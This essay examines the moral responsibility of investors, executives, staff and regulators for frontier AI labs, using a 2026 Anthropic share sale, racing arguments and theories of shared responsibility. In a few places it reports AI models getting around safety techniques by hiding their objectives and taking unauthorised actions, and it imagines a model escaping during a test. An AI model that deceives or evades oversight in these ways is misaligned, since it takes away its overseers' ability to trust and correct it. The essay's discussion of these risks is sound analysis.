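To estimate how strong that effect might be, suppose that buying $1 million of existing shares raises the value of a $1.5 trillion company by $1 million. If the company later sells $20 billion of new shares, the higher price lets it issue slightly fewer of them, which saves its existing owners about $13,000. Each dollar spent on existing shares is then worth about 1.3 cents to those owners, and less if someone else would have bought the shares anyway.

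The effect on price is uncertain. If one investor avoids a share, its price falls slightly, which gives someone else a reason to buy it, as Carpendale explains in a report for Animal Ask, an adviser to animal charities. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compares withdrawing investment with eating less meat. In both cases, the effect on production depends on how strongly everyone else responds to the change in price.

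The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen have studied how much ethical investors raise a company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract money. In a standard model of such a boycott, the increase is roughly

P × f × (1 − ρ²) × φ / (1 − φ).

P is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset, f is the avoided companies' share of the market, φ is the share of investors' money that avoids them, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and the rest of the market's. If P is 6%, f is 2%, ρ is 0.7 and 10% of investors' money avoids these companies, their cost of capital rises by about 0.007 percentage points, or $7 million a year on $100 billion. If half of investors' money avoids them, it rises by about 0.06 points. This assumes that the avoided shares are as volatile as the market. If they were three times as volatile,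 the effect would be nine times as large, but still small.

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked at companies that joined or left the FTSE USA 4Good, a leading American index of socially responsible companies. They found no detectable effect on those companies' cost of capital, and concluded that ethical investing changes the cost of capital too little to affect real investment decisions much.

Other evidence suggests that investors and lenders can affect companies by avoiding them. The economists Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares had earned higher returns than comparable shares, as we would expect if many investors avoided them. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee studied banks that adopted policies against lending to coal companies. The affected companies borrowed less and were more likely to close coal plants than companies whose banks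 had no such policies.

These findings are compatible, because a listed company has millions of possible shareholders while a borrower may have only a few possible banks. For AI, they suggest that refusing to fund a private round or make a large loan has much more effect than refusing to buy shares on the stock exchange.

### Comparing five funders

The table compares five funders of a lab that is wronging the public.

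| Funder | Where the money goes | How easily others could replace it | What the funder knows and controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early venture investor | To the lab | Often with difficulty | The founders' plans; sometimes a board seat |
| Supplier that invests | To the lab, which may spend it on the supplier's products | The cash fairly easily, the chips with difficulty | The technology and the lab's orders; often no vote |
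| Lender to a data centre | To a building that the lab will use | With difficulty if the loan is very large | The lease; the conditions of the loan |
| Buyer of new shares | To the lab | Very easily if the sale is oversubscribed | The prospectus; almost no control |
| Index-fund saver | Mostly to previous shareholders | Almost completely | Very little |

Early venture investors probably contribute the most per dollar. Anthropic's first large round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, about 0.1% of what its 2026 share sale raised, but without that early money the company might not have survived to hold the later sale. Investors who backed what looked like an ordinary software company can reasonably say they couldn't foresee what the lab would become, but those who invested because the founders hoped to build AI that could transform the world can't.

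Suppliers may contribute the most in total, because they provide both money and hardware. They also tend to supply several labs at once, and a chipmaker that equips all the competitors contributes to the race as well as to any one lab's conduct. Google is unusual because it funds Anthropic while running a competing frontier lab of its own.

The bank that arranges a large data-centre loan should come next, ahead of most shareholders. It would rank higher if the lab had no other way to get the building, and lower if a dozen banks were competing to arrange the loan. An insurer that later buys a small piece of the loan would rank much lower.

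Someone who bought $5,000 of shares in Anthropic's offering gave the company about $4,900 and earlier shareholders the rest. If other buyers would have replaced 99% of that $4,900, the purchase added only about $49 to the company's funding. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set aside up to 20% of the shares for small buyers, so they were important as a group. Each contributed little, but those who had read the prospectus did so knowingly.

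The philosopher Bruce Langtry's *The Ethics of Shareholding* takes a stricter view, concluding that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that is behaving badly unless the buyer is able and willing to prevent the misbehaviour. If Anthropic were behaving badly, almost every outside investor would be wrong to buy its shares under this rule. The rule gives powerful investors a good reason to use their power. But it seems too strict for small ones, because it treats a $50 purchase of existing shares like a $5 billion purchase of new ones.

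The last case is a saver in an index fund. If a lab makes up 2% of the fund, a saver with $50,000 in it owns $1,000 of the lab's shares. At 1.3 cents per dollar, that holding benefits the lab's other owners by about $13, before allowing for replacement. *Saving for Retirement without Harming Others* adds that Americans are under heavy pressure to save through workplace pension plans, most of which offer no ethical funds. It proposes requiring the plans to offer some, which would give savers a choice but also make it harder for them to excuse their investments by saying they had no alternative.

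The philosopher Avery Kolers takes a stricter view of savers. Kolers counts many ordinary financial arrangements as investment, and thinks that everyone who takes part in them shares responsibility for what companies do. Almost any standard investment will involve some immoral activity, so Kolers reaches the "austere conclusion" that people must withdraw. In some circumstances, however, they may stay invested if they use shareholder activism to press companies towards moral goals.

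The austere conclusion is too demanding for people whose contribution is tiny, especially if withdrawing means an insecure old age. Kolers's way out is also hard for them to use, because the fund manager casts their votes. But savers can tell the manager how they want it to vote, or ask their employer for a different fund. Spending an hour on that seems a reasonable thing to ask of someone whose shares are worth $13 to a lab's other owners.

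## Testing the reasons executives and funders give for going ahead

Some executives and funders go ahead because they think the benefits of AI justify the risk. Others give reasons that are supposed to hold even for people who doubt that. Most of these reasons depend on facts about rivals, laws or money, so we can ask what would have to be true for each to hold.

### Someone less careful would build it anyway

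Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, reports Elon Musk's view that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first.

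The argument that a careless lab would build the technology anyway justifies a careful lab's entry only if the careless lab is likely to build it about as soon on its own, and if the careful lab's entry lowers the total danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful lab whose system would have a 10% chance of causing one then enters, and each lab is equally likely to finish first. If only the winner's system matters, the risk falls to 15%. But if competition makes both labs hurry and raises both risks by half, the average becomes 22.5%, and the careful lab should have stayed out. Its entry helps only if racing raises the risks by less than a third. If the careful lab has only a 20% chance of winning, the increase must be less than about a ninth.

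The careless lab may also finish its own system later. If the two systems pose separate risks of 20% and 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, even if nobody hurries. Samin, in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. The careful lab therefore needs some way to make the other lab's system safer or to protect people from it.

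The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the research with more enthusiasm. If only results matter, George should accept. Williams objected that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't for the other chemist's. A rule that requires him to abandon his deepest convictions whenever someone worse would take his place leaves him with hardly any convictions of his own.

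That objection is weaker when billions of lives are at stake. Williams thought results could sometimes outweigh it, for example when a traveller can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and a captain will otherwise kill all twenty. But George's case supports the labs less than it seems to, because the weapons job exists whether or not he takes it. An engineer who joins an existing lab may be in George's position, but the founders of a new lab and the investors who fund it are adding a competitor.

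People who decide to found another lab are also likely to be unusually optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for all. Suppose that a new lab would do one unit of net harm, and that each possible founder's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the lab would do good. If five people judge independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one makes this mistake, and with ten people the chance is 82%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of wrongly going ahead would be 3%.

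The history of the labs fits this pattern well. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders. If each of the three labs thinks it is the most careful, at least two are wrong. A founder can reply that the curse matters less once somebody careless has started, since holding back no longer prevents the race. That is true, but the founder may also be too optimistic about being more careful. Before going ahead, a founder or funder should find out why other well-informed people decided against it.

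### Whether new labs made their rivals faster

The best evidence that Anthropic's entry sped up a rival is Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's 2023 report in The Atlantic that OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT quickly after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. ChatGPT then set off a panic at Google. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, had worried about this effect from the start. "This is proliferation," he said of the new company in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

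Anthropic's founding probably brought ChatGPT forward somewhat, but OpenAI would almost certainly have released something like it before long. OpenAI had already built GPT-3 and taken $1 billion from Microsoft before Anthropic existed, so it wasn't waiting for a competitor. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in 2022 but didn't release it to the public until March 2023. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released it much earlier but held back over safety.

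OpenAI's own entry seems to have made a much bigger difference. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao concludes that other companies and investors, including Chinese ones, put very large sums into language models only after ChatGPT had shown what the models could do. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, argued for building it quickly so that OpenAI would have time to make it safe before competitors caught up, but the lead didn't last. So a lab founded partly out of concern for safety probably made the race start sooner.

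This also weakens the argument about competing with China, at least as a reason for having started. It is a better reason for continuing, because Chinese companies now build strong models whatever any one American lab does. Even so, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, describes what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" among his former colleagues about both OpenAI and China (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

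Executives and funders who say they must go ahead because rivals will should be able to name a fact that would make them stop. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He left in late 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. A lab that would carry on even if its rivals slowed down must have some other reason for building.

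### A careful lab can influence the others

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety measures attract customers and staff, and competitors copy them. For this to justify going ahead, the measures that spread would have to reduce the danger by more than Anthropic's presence increases it. Anthropic would also have to keep them when they became expensive.

Competitors seem to have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR. But the British government had asked the labs for safety policies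 before its 2023 AI summit, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have published theirs without Anthropic's example.

Anthropic has also tried to influence governments. It endorsed a California law, passed in September 2025, that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Amodei's calls for mandatory government vetting set him apart from the rest of the industry. A lab near the frontier can tell lawmakers from experience that a rule is workable, which is harder for a university or a campaign group.

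The evidence is worse for measures that would make a lab lose its lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that it will accept outside evaluators in its offices but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In his reading, the company's business plan centers on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

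The argument that a lab must stay at the frontier to have influence works best for measures that labs can adopt with little sacrifice, such as publishing plans and admitting inspectors. These measures could still be very valuable if inspectors find something that makes a government act. But a lab that makes this argument will find it hard to use its influence in what might be the most important way, by stopping first and asking others to follow.

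Funders make the same argument on a smaller scale. Tallinn put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, to "displace money that doesn't care". He chose not to take a board seat at Anthropic and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who shared his worries. In 2023 Anthropic and the other labs he had funded declined to sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and he told Semafor that "Plan A failed." He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab, but wasn't sure anyone should be doing what it did. An investor who led a $124 million round had little influence, so someone who buys a few shares now should expect none.

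### Leaving and staying

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In the post announcing his resignation, he asked other researchers whether to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or demand different conditions. He left two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, which makes his warning more credible, though he still has shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

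Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon, so his absence may hardly slow the company. But his post had more than 115 million views within two days, so his resignation probably had more effect as a warning than as a loss of labour. Later resignations may have less effect, since the public can get used to them.

Marks and his colleague Evan Hubinger share Coxon's fears but have stayed. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger says that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks says that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". They are right to stay only if their work reduces the danger more than it adds to it by speeding up the lab. The two effects can be close in size, because a model that follows instructions better is also easier to sell.

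Coxon, who left, and Marks and Hubinger, who stayed, could all have chosen correctly. Coxon worked on training models, while Marks and Hubinger work on understanding and controlling them. A researcher whose work mainly makes models more powerful has a weaker case for staying than one who looks for their faults. Staff can also help to slow a lab from inside. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

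By November, doubts had spread to unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees no longer thought the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

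Anonymous sources can't tell us what share of the staff has these doubts. If the doubts are justified, though, they seriously weaken the argument that a careful lab should develop advanced AI first, because a lab that can't control its model doesn't protect anyone by having it before a careless competitor does. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," so holding back its release may not help much either.

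### Directors and fund managers owe a duty to investors

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic version of this argument in a 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine. He argued that executives work for the owners, who generally want "to make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. Executives may give their own money to good causes. But if they spend the company's money to cut pollution more than the law or the company's interests require, they are in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the tax, though nobody elected them to do either.

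The argument that a company should pursue profit within the law works only if someone else deals with the harm it causes. Friedman expected governments to do so, but they don't yet tax the largest risks AI labs create, and courts and insurers can't make labs pay for them. The argument is weaker still for a company that lobbies against the rules it says governments should make.

The philosopher Joseph Heath accepts that executives should normally seek profit. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets them do so because competition for profit usually gives people more of what they want at a lower cost. It stops doing this when companies make money by pushing costs onto others or exploiting customers' ignorance, so executives shouldn't seek profit in those ways even if they are legal. A lab that skips a safety test because strangers would bear most of the harm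 breaks this rule. But if only one lab follows the rule, it may lose its market to one that doesn't, and the public could end up less safe. This brings back the argument about careless rivals, which is subject to the same conditions as before.

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales question whether shareholders want only money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they agree with Friedman that companies should leave charity to shareholders, who can give away a dollar as easily as a company can. But shareholders often can't undo a company's damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose a $1.5 trillion lab could spend $15 billion on safety and spare strangers $100 billion of expected harm. Someone with $10,000 of shares would bear $100 of the cost. Many people would vote to pay that, and no $100 donation could prevent as much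 harm. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to poll their shareholders on such choices. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes, which limits what a poll could change there, but a poll would at least stop directors from assuming they know what shareholders want.

Fund managers have less freedom than directors, because they look after other people's savings and shouldn't spend them on their own moral views. But a pension fund also owns shares in many of the other companies that an accident would damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab makes up 2% of a fund and that racing makes the lab's shares worth 10% more, which adds 0.2% to the fund. If racing also adds one percentage point to the chance of a crash that takes 30% off everything else, the fund's average loss from that added risk is about 0.29%, which is more than it gains. In that case, the duty to savers is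 a reason to oppose the race. If faster AI made the fund's other companies more profitable, the fund could gain overall.

American courts let directors use their own judgment about a company's long-term interests, so few could lose a lawsuit for ordering another safety test. Nor are directors entitled to do something on shareholders' behalf that the shareholders had no right to do themselves. People put at risk have the same complaint when the person endangering them is working for somebody else.

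### The profits will be given away or spent on safety

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to "donate 80% of our wealth". Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. Such gifts justify an investment only if they come in time and remove more danger than the investment adds.

Suppose that investing $1 million in a lab adds as much danger as $100,000 of good safety research removes. If the shares grow to $10 million and the investor gives a tenth of that to such research, the gift removes ten times as much danger as the investment added. The numbers are invented, but early investors in Anthropic have made returns far larger than tenfold. This kind of offsetting is also easier to defend than most. Someone who injures one person and pays for another's operation still owes something to the first. But a catastrophe would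 threaten everyone, so a donor who reduces that risk by more than they raised it leaves the people they endangered safer.

AI shares may also pay out when donations to safety research do the most good. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a donated dollar does three times as much good if it advances quickly. An ordinary fund doubles in either case. AI shares triple if progress is fast and stay flat if it is slow, so their average return is the same. Per dollar invested, the ordinary fund does 0.5 × 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 4 units of good, while the AI shares do 0.5 × 3 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 5. But an investor could get the same benefit from existing shares without giving the lab any new money, so the argument supports owning AI shares more than it supports funding a lab.

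The promised gifts may never arrive. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, said he planned to give away his fortune, but the profit on FTX's Anthropic shares went towards repaying its creditors. Tallinn has acknowledged that he can't easily sell shares in private companies, so his approach works badly if the danger comes soon. And money spent on good causes doesn't always reduce the danger the company creates. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The research is useful, but it won't help anyone control a model, and the sum equals about one day of the company's sales at its third-quarter rate.

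The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down an invitation to join Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at about $1 billion. Dai didn't want to add to the risk of extinction, or to signal that another lab was a good idea and that its leaders would be careful enough. Dai gave these reasons in a 2025 online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025), which proposes letting companies develop AGI under government rules while investors worldwide buy shares in them.

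One commenter replied that Dai's money was too small to matter, and that Dai could have invested and said publicly that it wasn't an endorsement. Another answered that early money is harder to replace, and that many of Anthropic's first employees joined because it seemed to have the support of people worried about safety. Investors who criticise a company may be shut out of its next funding round. They also lose money if they campaign successfully for rules that reduce the company's value.

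The shares would have multiplied in value hundreds of times, but Dai later said there was nothing to regret, partly because it is hard to find people to fund who won't end up doing more harm than good. If Dai is right about that, giving the profits away is a poor justification for investing, but it is a fairly strong one if Tallinn is right that he can find good safety work to support and that founders like Anthropic's could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Neither can prove it, but Dai's choice at least avoids adding a danger and then relying on a later gift to remove it.

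Dai also objected that Bostrom's proposal would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises Bostrom's reply that it might be wrong to punish people financially for following the incentives that existed when they acted. He thinks moral praise and blame are more suitable, though his proposal would allow somewhat higher taxes. This is a reasonable defence of letting early investors keep their profits, but it doesn't show that they were right to invest.

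### Buyers were warned

Nozick objected that a socialist society would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". A share sale looks like one of those acts. The company describes the dangers, and the buyer reads about them, pays anyway, and has little to complain about if the shares become worthless.

The warning could justify the danger itself only if the people who were warned were the only ones at risk, and they plainly aren't. DMNews says of everyone else, "Nobody asked the rest of us." People who save through index funds may not have read the warning either.

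Even the buyers, if they relied on Anthropic's prospectus, may have accepted the chance of a bad investment without seriously considering the chance of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger a good deal, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

If anything, the warning makes investors more responsible for what follows. A passenger who gets into a car after the driver admits to being drunk has accepted some risk of injury. But a passenger who also paid for the petrol can't use that admission as a defence if the car hits a pedestrian.

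## Dividing responsibility among firms, executives, investors and regulators

When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, it is fairly easy to decide what the driver and the passenger who paid for the petrol each did wrong, because there are only two of them. If a frontier lab's model caused serious damage, hundreds of engineers, managers, directors, bankers, shareholders and officials might have played some part. Most could truthfully say that they did a small piece of the work and trusted others to do the rest.

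### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Blaming only the person at the top ignores advisers and staff who had influence, while blaming everyone equally holds a clerk as responsible as a minister. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions contributed to the outcome, and whether that person had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

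Suppose a model escapes during a test. An engineer had switched off its guardrails because the test plan required it. A manager had approved the plan because the security team had certified the container, but the team had certified it for last year's weaker model and nobody had told them about the new one. An executive had brought the test forward to beat a rival's launch, knowing that this left no time to repeat the security checks. The engineer has a good excuse. The security team has a partial one, since they could have asked which model the lab would test. The executive has the weakest excuse, because they knew the checks would not be repeated and had the authority to delay the test.

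Holding a lab's executives responsible for its conduct doesn't make its investors any less responsible, and the reverse is also true. Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that responsibility is not "a bucket in which less remains when some is apportioned out." If three people roll a neighbour's car into a lake, they are no less to blame if a fourth helps them push. Someone who barely touched the car may deserve less blame, but only because of how little that person did.

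Compensation is a fixed total. The three people owe their neighbour $30,000 between them, however guilty each one is, and once one of them has paid it all, the neighbour has no further claim. Some American states let a victim collect the full amount from any one wrongdoer. Others limit each wrongdoer's liability to a share, so if one of three equally guilty people is bankrupt, the neighbour loses $10,000.

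People can also have a duty to prevent harm they did nothing to start. A passer-by who could stop a rolling car by putting a brick under its wheel ought to do so. But ten passers-by may each leave it to the others, so it helps to give somebody the job in advance. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson recommends making particular people answerable for overseeing an organisation's procedures, so that there is always somebody to blame for a faulty one.

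### Whether a company itself can be blamed

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no warning light on the bridge to show they were open. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But a manslaughter case against the company failed in 1990, because English law required prosecutors to prove that a senior person was individually guilty.

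The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that the company itself can be responsible in cases like this. In their view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand the options and get evidence about them, and controls which one it takes. A company with a board, records and settled procedures can meet all these conditions. It can also make a decision that most of its directors think is wrong, as in this invented vote on releasing a model.

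| | Are the tests good enough? | Is the model secure enough? | Should we release it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Director A** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes separately on the tests and on security, and its policy is to release any model that passes both votes, it will release this one even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. The company's procedure produced the decision, so it makes sense to criticise the company for it.

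The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003) that companies act only through people. Blaming the company can let guilty people escape and make innocent people pay. In 2015, for example, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over an ignition switch that the company had linked to 124 deaths. Prosecutors charged no employees. Shareholders bore the cost, and many of them had bought their shares long after an engineer approved the switch.

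List and Pettit can reply that the company's responsibility adds to that of its members. A director who voted for a bad procedure, or who noticed its results and said nothing, is still responsible for doing so. The theory doesn't excuse executives, though a prosecutor who wants a quick settlement may use it that way. It is also less necessary for a frontier lab than for a ferry company, because a lab's founders often hold both the top jobs and a majority of the votes. We should examine what the founders did before we turn to the company's guilt.

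### How people behave when their choice may not matter

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested whether people behave worse in groups. Participants could take 10 euros and let the experimenters kill a healthy mouse, or give up the money and save it. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment. When people decided alone about one mouse, about 46% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, knowing that all eight mice would die if even one person took the money. Nearly 60% of the participants in these groups took it.

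Participants' beliefs explained much of the difference. People were more willing to take the money when they thought their choice was unlikely to matter. The researchers found the same effect in a version about charity, and it grew when people made the choice a second time.

The rule itself did even more harm than the change in behaviour. If each of the eight had remained 46% likely to take the money, the chance of at least one doing so would still have been 1 − 0.54⁸, or over 99%. For the same reason, a lab that needs just one large backer and has eight candidates is likely to find one, even if most of them refuse on principle.

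*Shifting the Blame* (Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment on delegation in groups of four. One person could give everybody 5 points, give 9 each to themselves and a partner and 1 each to the other two, or let the partner choose between these splits. Afterwards, one of the two people with no say could pay a point to take points away from the others. The person who chose the unfair split received most of the punishment, even when that was the partner acting after the first person had delegated. More than half of those who could delegate did so when they could be punished, compared with about one in six when they couldn't.

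Both experiments involved small sums and people who would probably never meet again. Directors know one another, keep minutes and have legal duties. They can also argue, resign or speak publicly, so their influence goes beyond their votes. But a director's vote alone can feel unimportant, because on a board of seven it decides the result only if the other six split evenly. If each of those six is independently 90% likely to approve a release, the chance of an even split is about 1.5%.

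The delegation result probably applies better to funds. A saver leaves the choice of shares to a fund manager, who leaves it to the company that compiles the index, and anyone angry about the outcome has to work out which of them to blame. The experiment shows that people blame the delegator less, but that doesn't mean they should, particularly when the delegator expected the unfair choice and shared in the gains.

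### Deciding who should act

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted to spend less time on blame and more on who should fix a problem. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), much of which is about factories with terrible working conditions, she suggests four considerations for working out what each person should do:

- **Power**: how much the person can influence the process that causes the harm.
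- **Privilege**: how much they gain from it, and so how much they could give up without real hardship.
- **Interest**: how much they would benefit from a change. This gives the victims a responsibility too, since they often understand the problem best.
- **Collective ability**: whether they belong to an organisation, such as a union or a shareholder group, that can already act together.

Under these criteria, governments, founders and the big suppliers bear the most responsibility in AI. A pension fund has less power than a chipmaker, but it can act for a million savers. Someone who lives near a data centre has a strong interest but little power, so it would be reasonable to expect them to attend a public meeting, but not much more.

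Young thought that blame makes people defensive and distracts them from acting. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to Young's book that this lets people off too easily. If someone has a duty to act and never does, we must at some point be able to blame them. Nussbaum is right, and her point is especially important for a danger that hasn't yet materialised, because today's duty to prevent an accident will be the basis for blame if the accident happens.

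### What Anthropic told the buyers of its shares

Anthropic's share sale of November 2026 is a good case to study because the company described its dangers and its chain of command in unusual detail. According to Anthropic, buyers paid $93.5 billion in the public offering, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to earlier shareholders who sold some of their shares. The $93.5 billion included $12.2 billion for extra shares that the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, had an option to buy. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares, bringing the total to $119.5 billion, or about 8% of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation.

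Anthropic's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" covers systems that people misuse or turn into weapons, as well as highly autonomous systems. The company admits that some of its staff share the concern. Nolan quotes its more specific warnings that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they are aligned "may decline as a result." The models also do a growing share of the company's safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company says the returns on its safety spending are unclear and that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

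The US Securities Act of 1933, which requires these warnings, lets buyers of the shares sue the company if its registration statement was wrong or misleading about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They can also sue the directors and underwriters, who have a defence if they investigated carefully. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told Ortutay that this openness is one of the great strengths of American markets.

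People who might die in the catastrophe but own no shares have no similar right. They cannot sue under the Securities Act on the ground that Anthropic understated the danger to them, though California's law on safety plans and incident reports does give the public some information.

The length of the warnings is a poor guide to the danger. SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, published 38 pages of risk factors, while Anthropic published 93. Anthropic may be franker, or its lawyers may be more cautious, since a specific warning helps to defend a company against lawsuits by disappointed investors. Either way, a majority of a company's directors must sign its registration statement, so Anthropic's directors won't be able to claim ignorance if one of these dangers materialises.

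### Who can stop Anthropic

Anthropic's public benefit charter lets its directors weigh more than shareholders' financial interests, a freedom most boards lack. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed that concern against the price. But in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), experts say Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The other listed companies with this legal form, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller, so there is little experience of how it works at Anthropic's size.

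Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the company keep its promise. It has five seats and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which lets them choose the other three, so ordinary shareholders cannot elect anyone without the founders' support. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warns voting shareholders that they may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

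In October the trust had less control than this suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors elected by the trust and one empty seat, so the trust had chosen only half of the six sitting directors. Under the certificate of incorporation then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust could change this by filling the seat. Leaving it empty during preparations for a record share sale was a strange choice for a body whose main power is to appoint directors.

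The founders also have a check on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and put the decision to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires nominating committee members to be independent directors, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. That exemption allows an executive to serve on a committee that can challenge the trust's decisions.

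Critics also question the trustees' independence. The founders helped choose the original trustees, who now choose their own successors. In August one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave the trust would be an easy fix.

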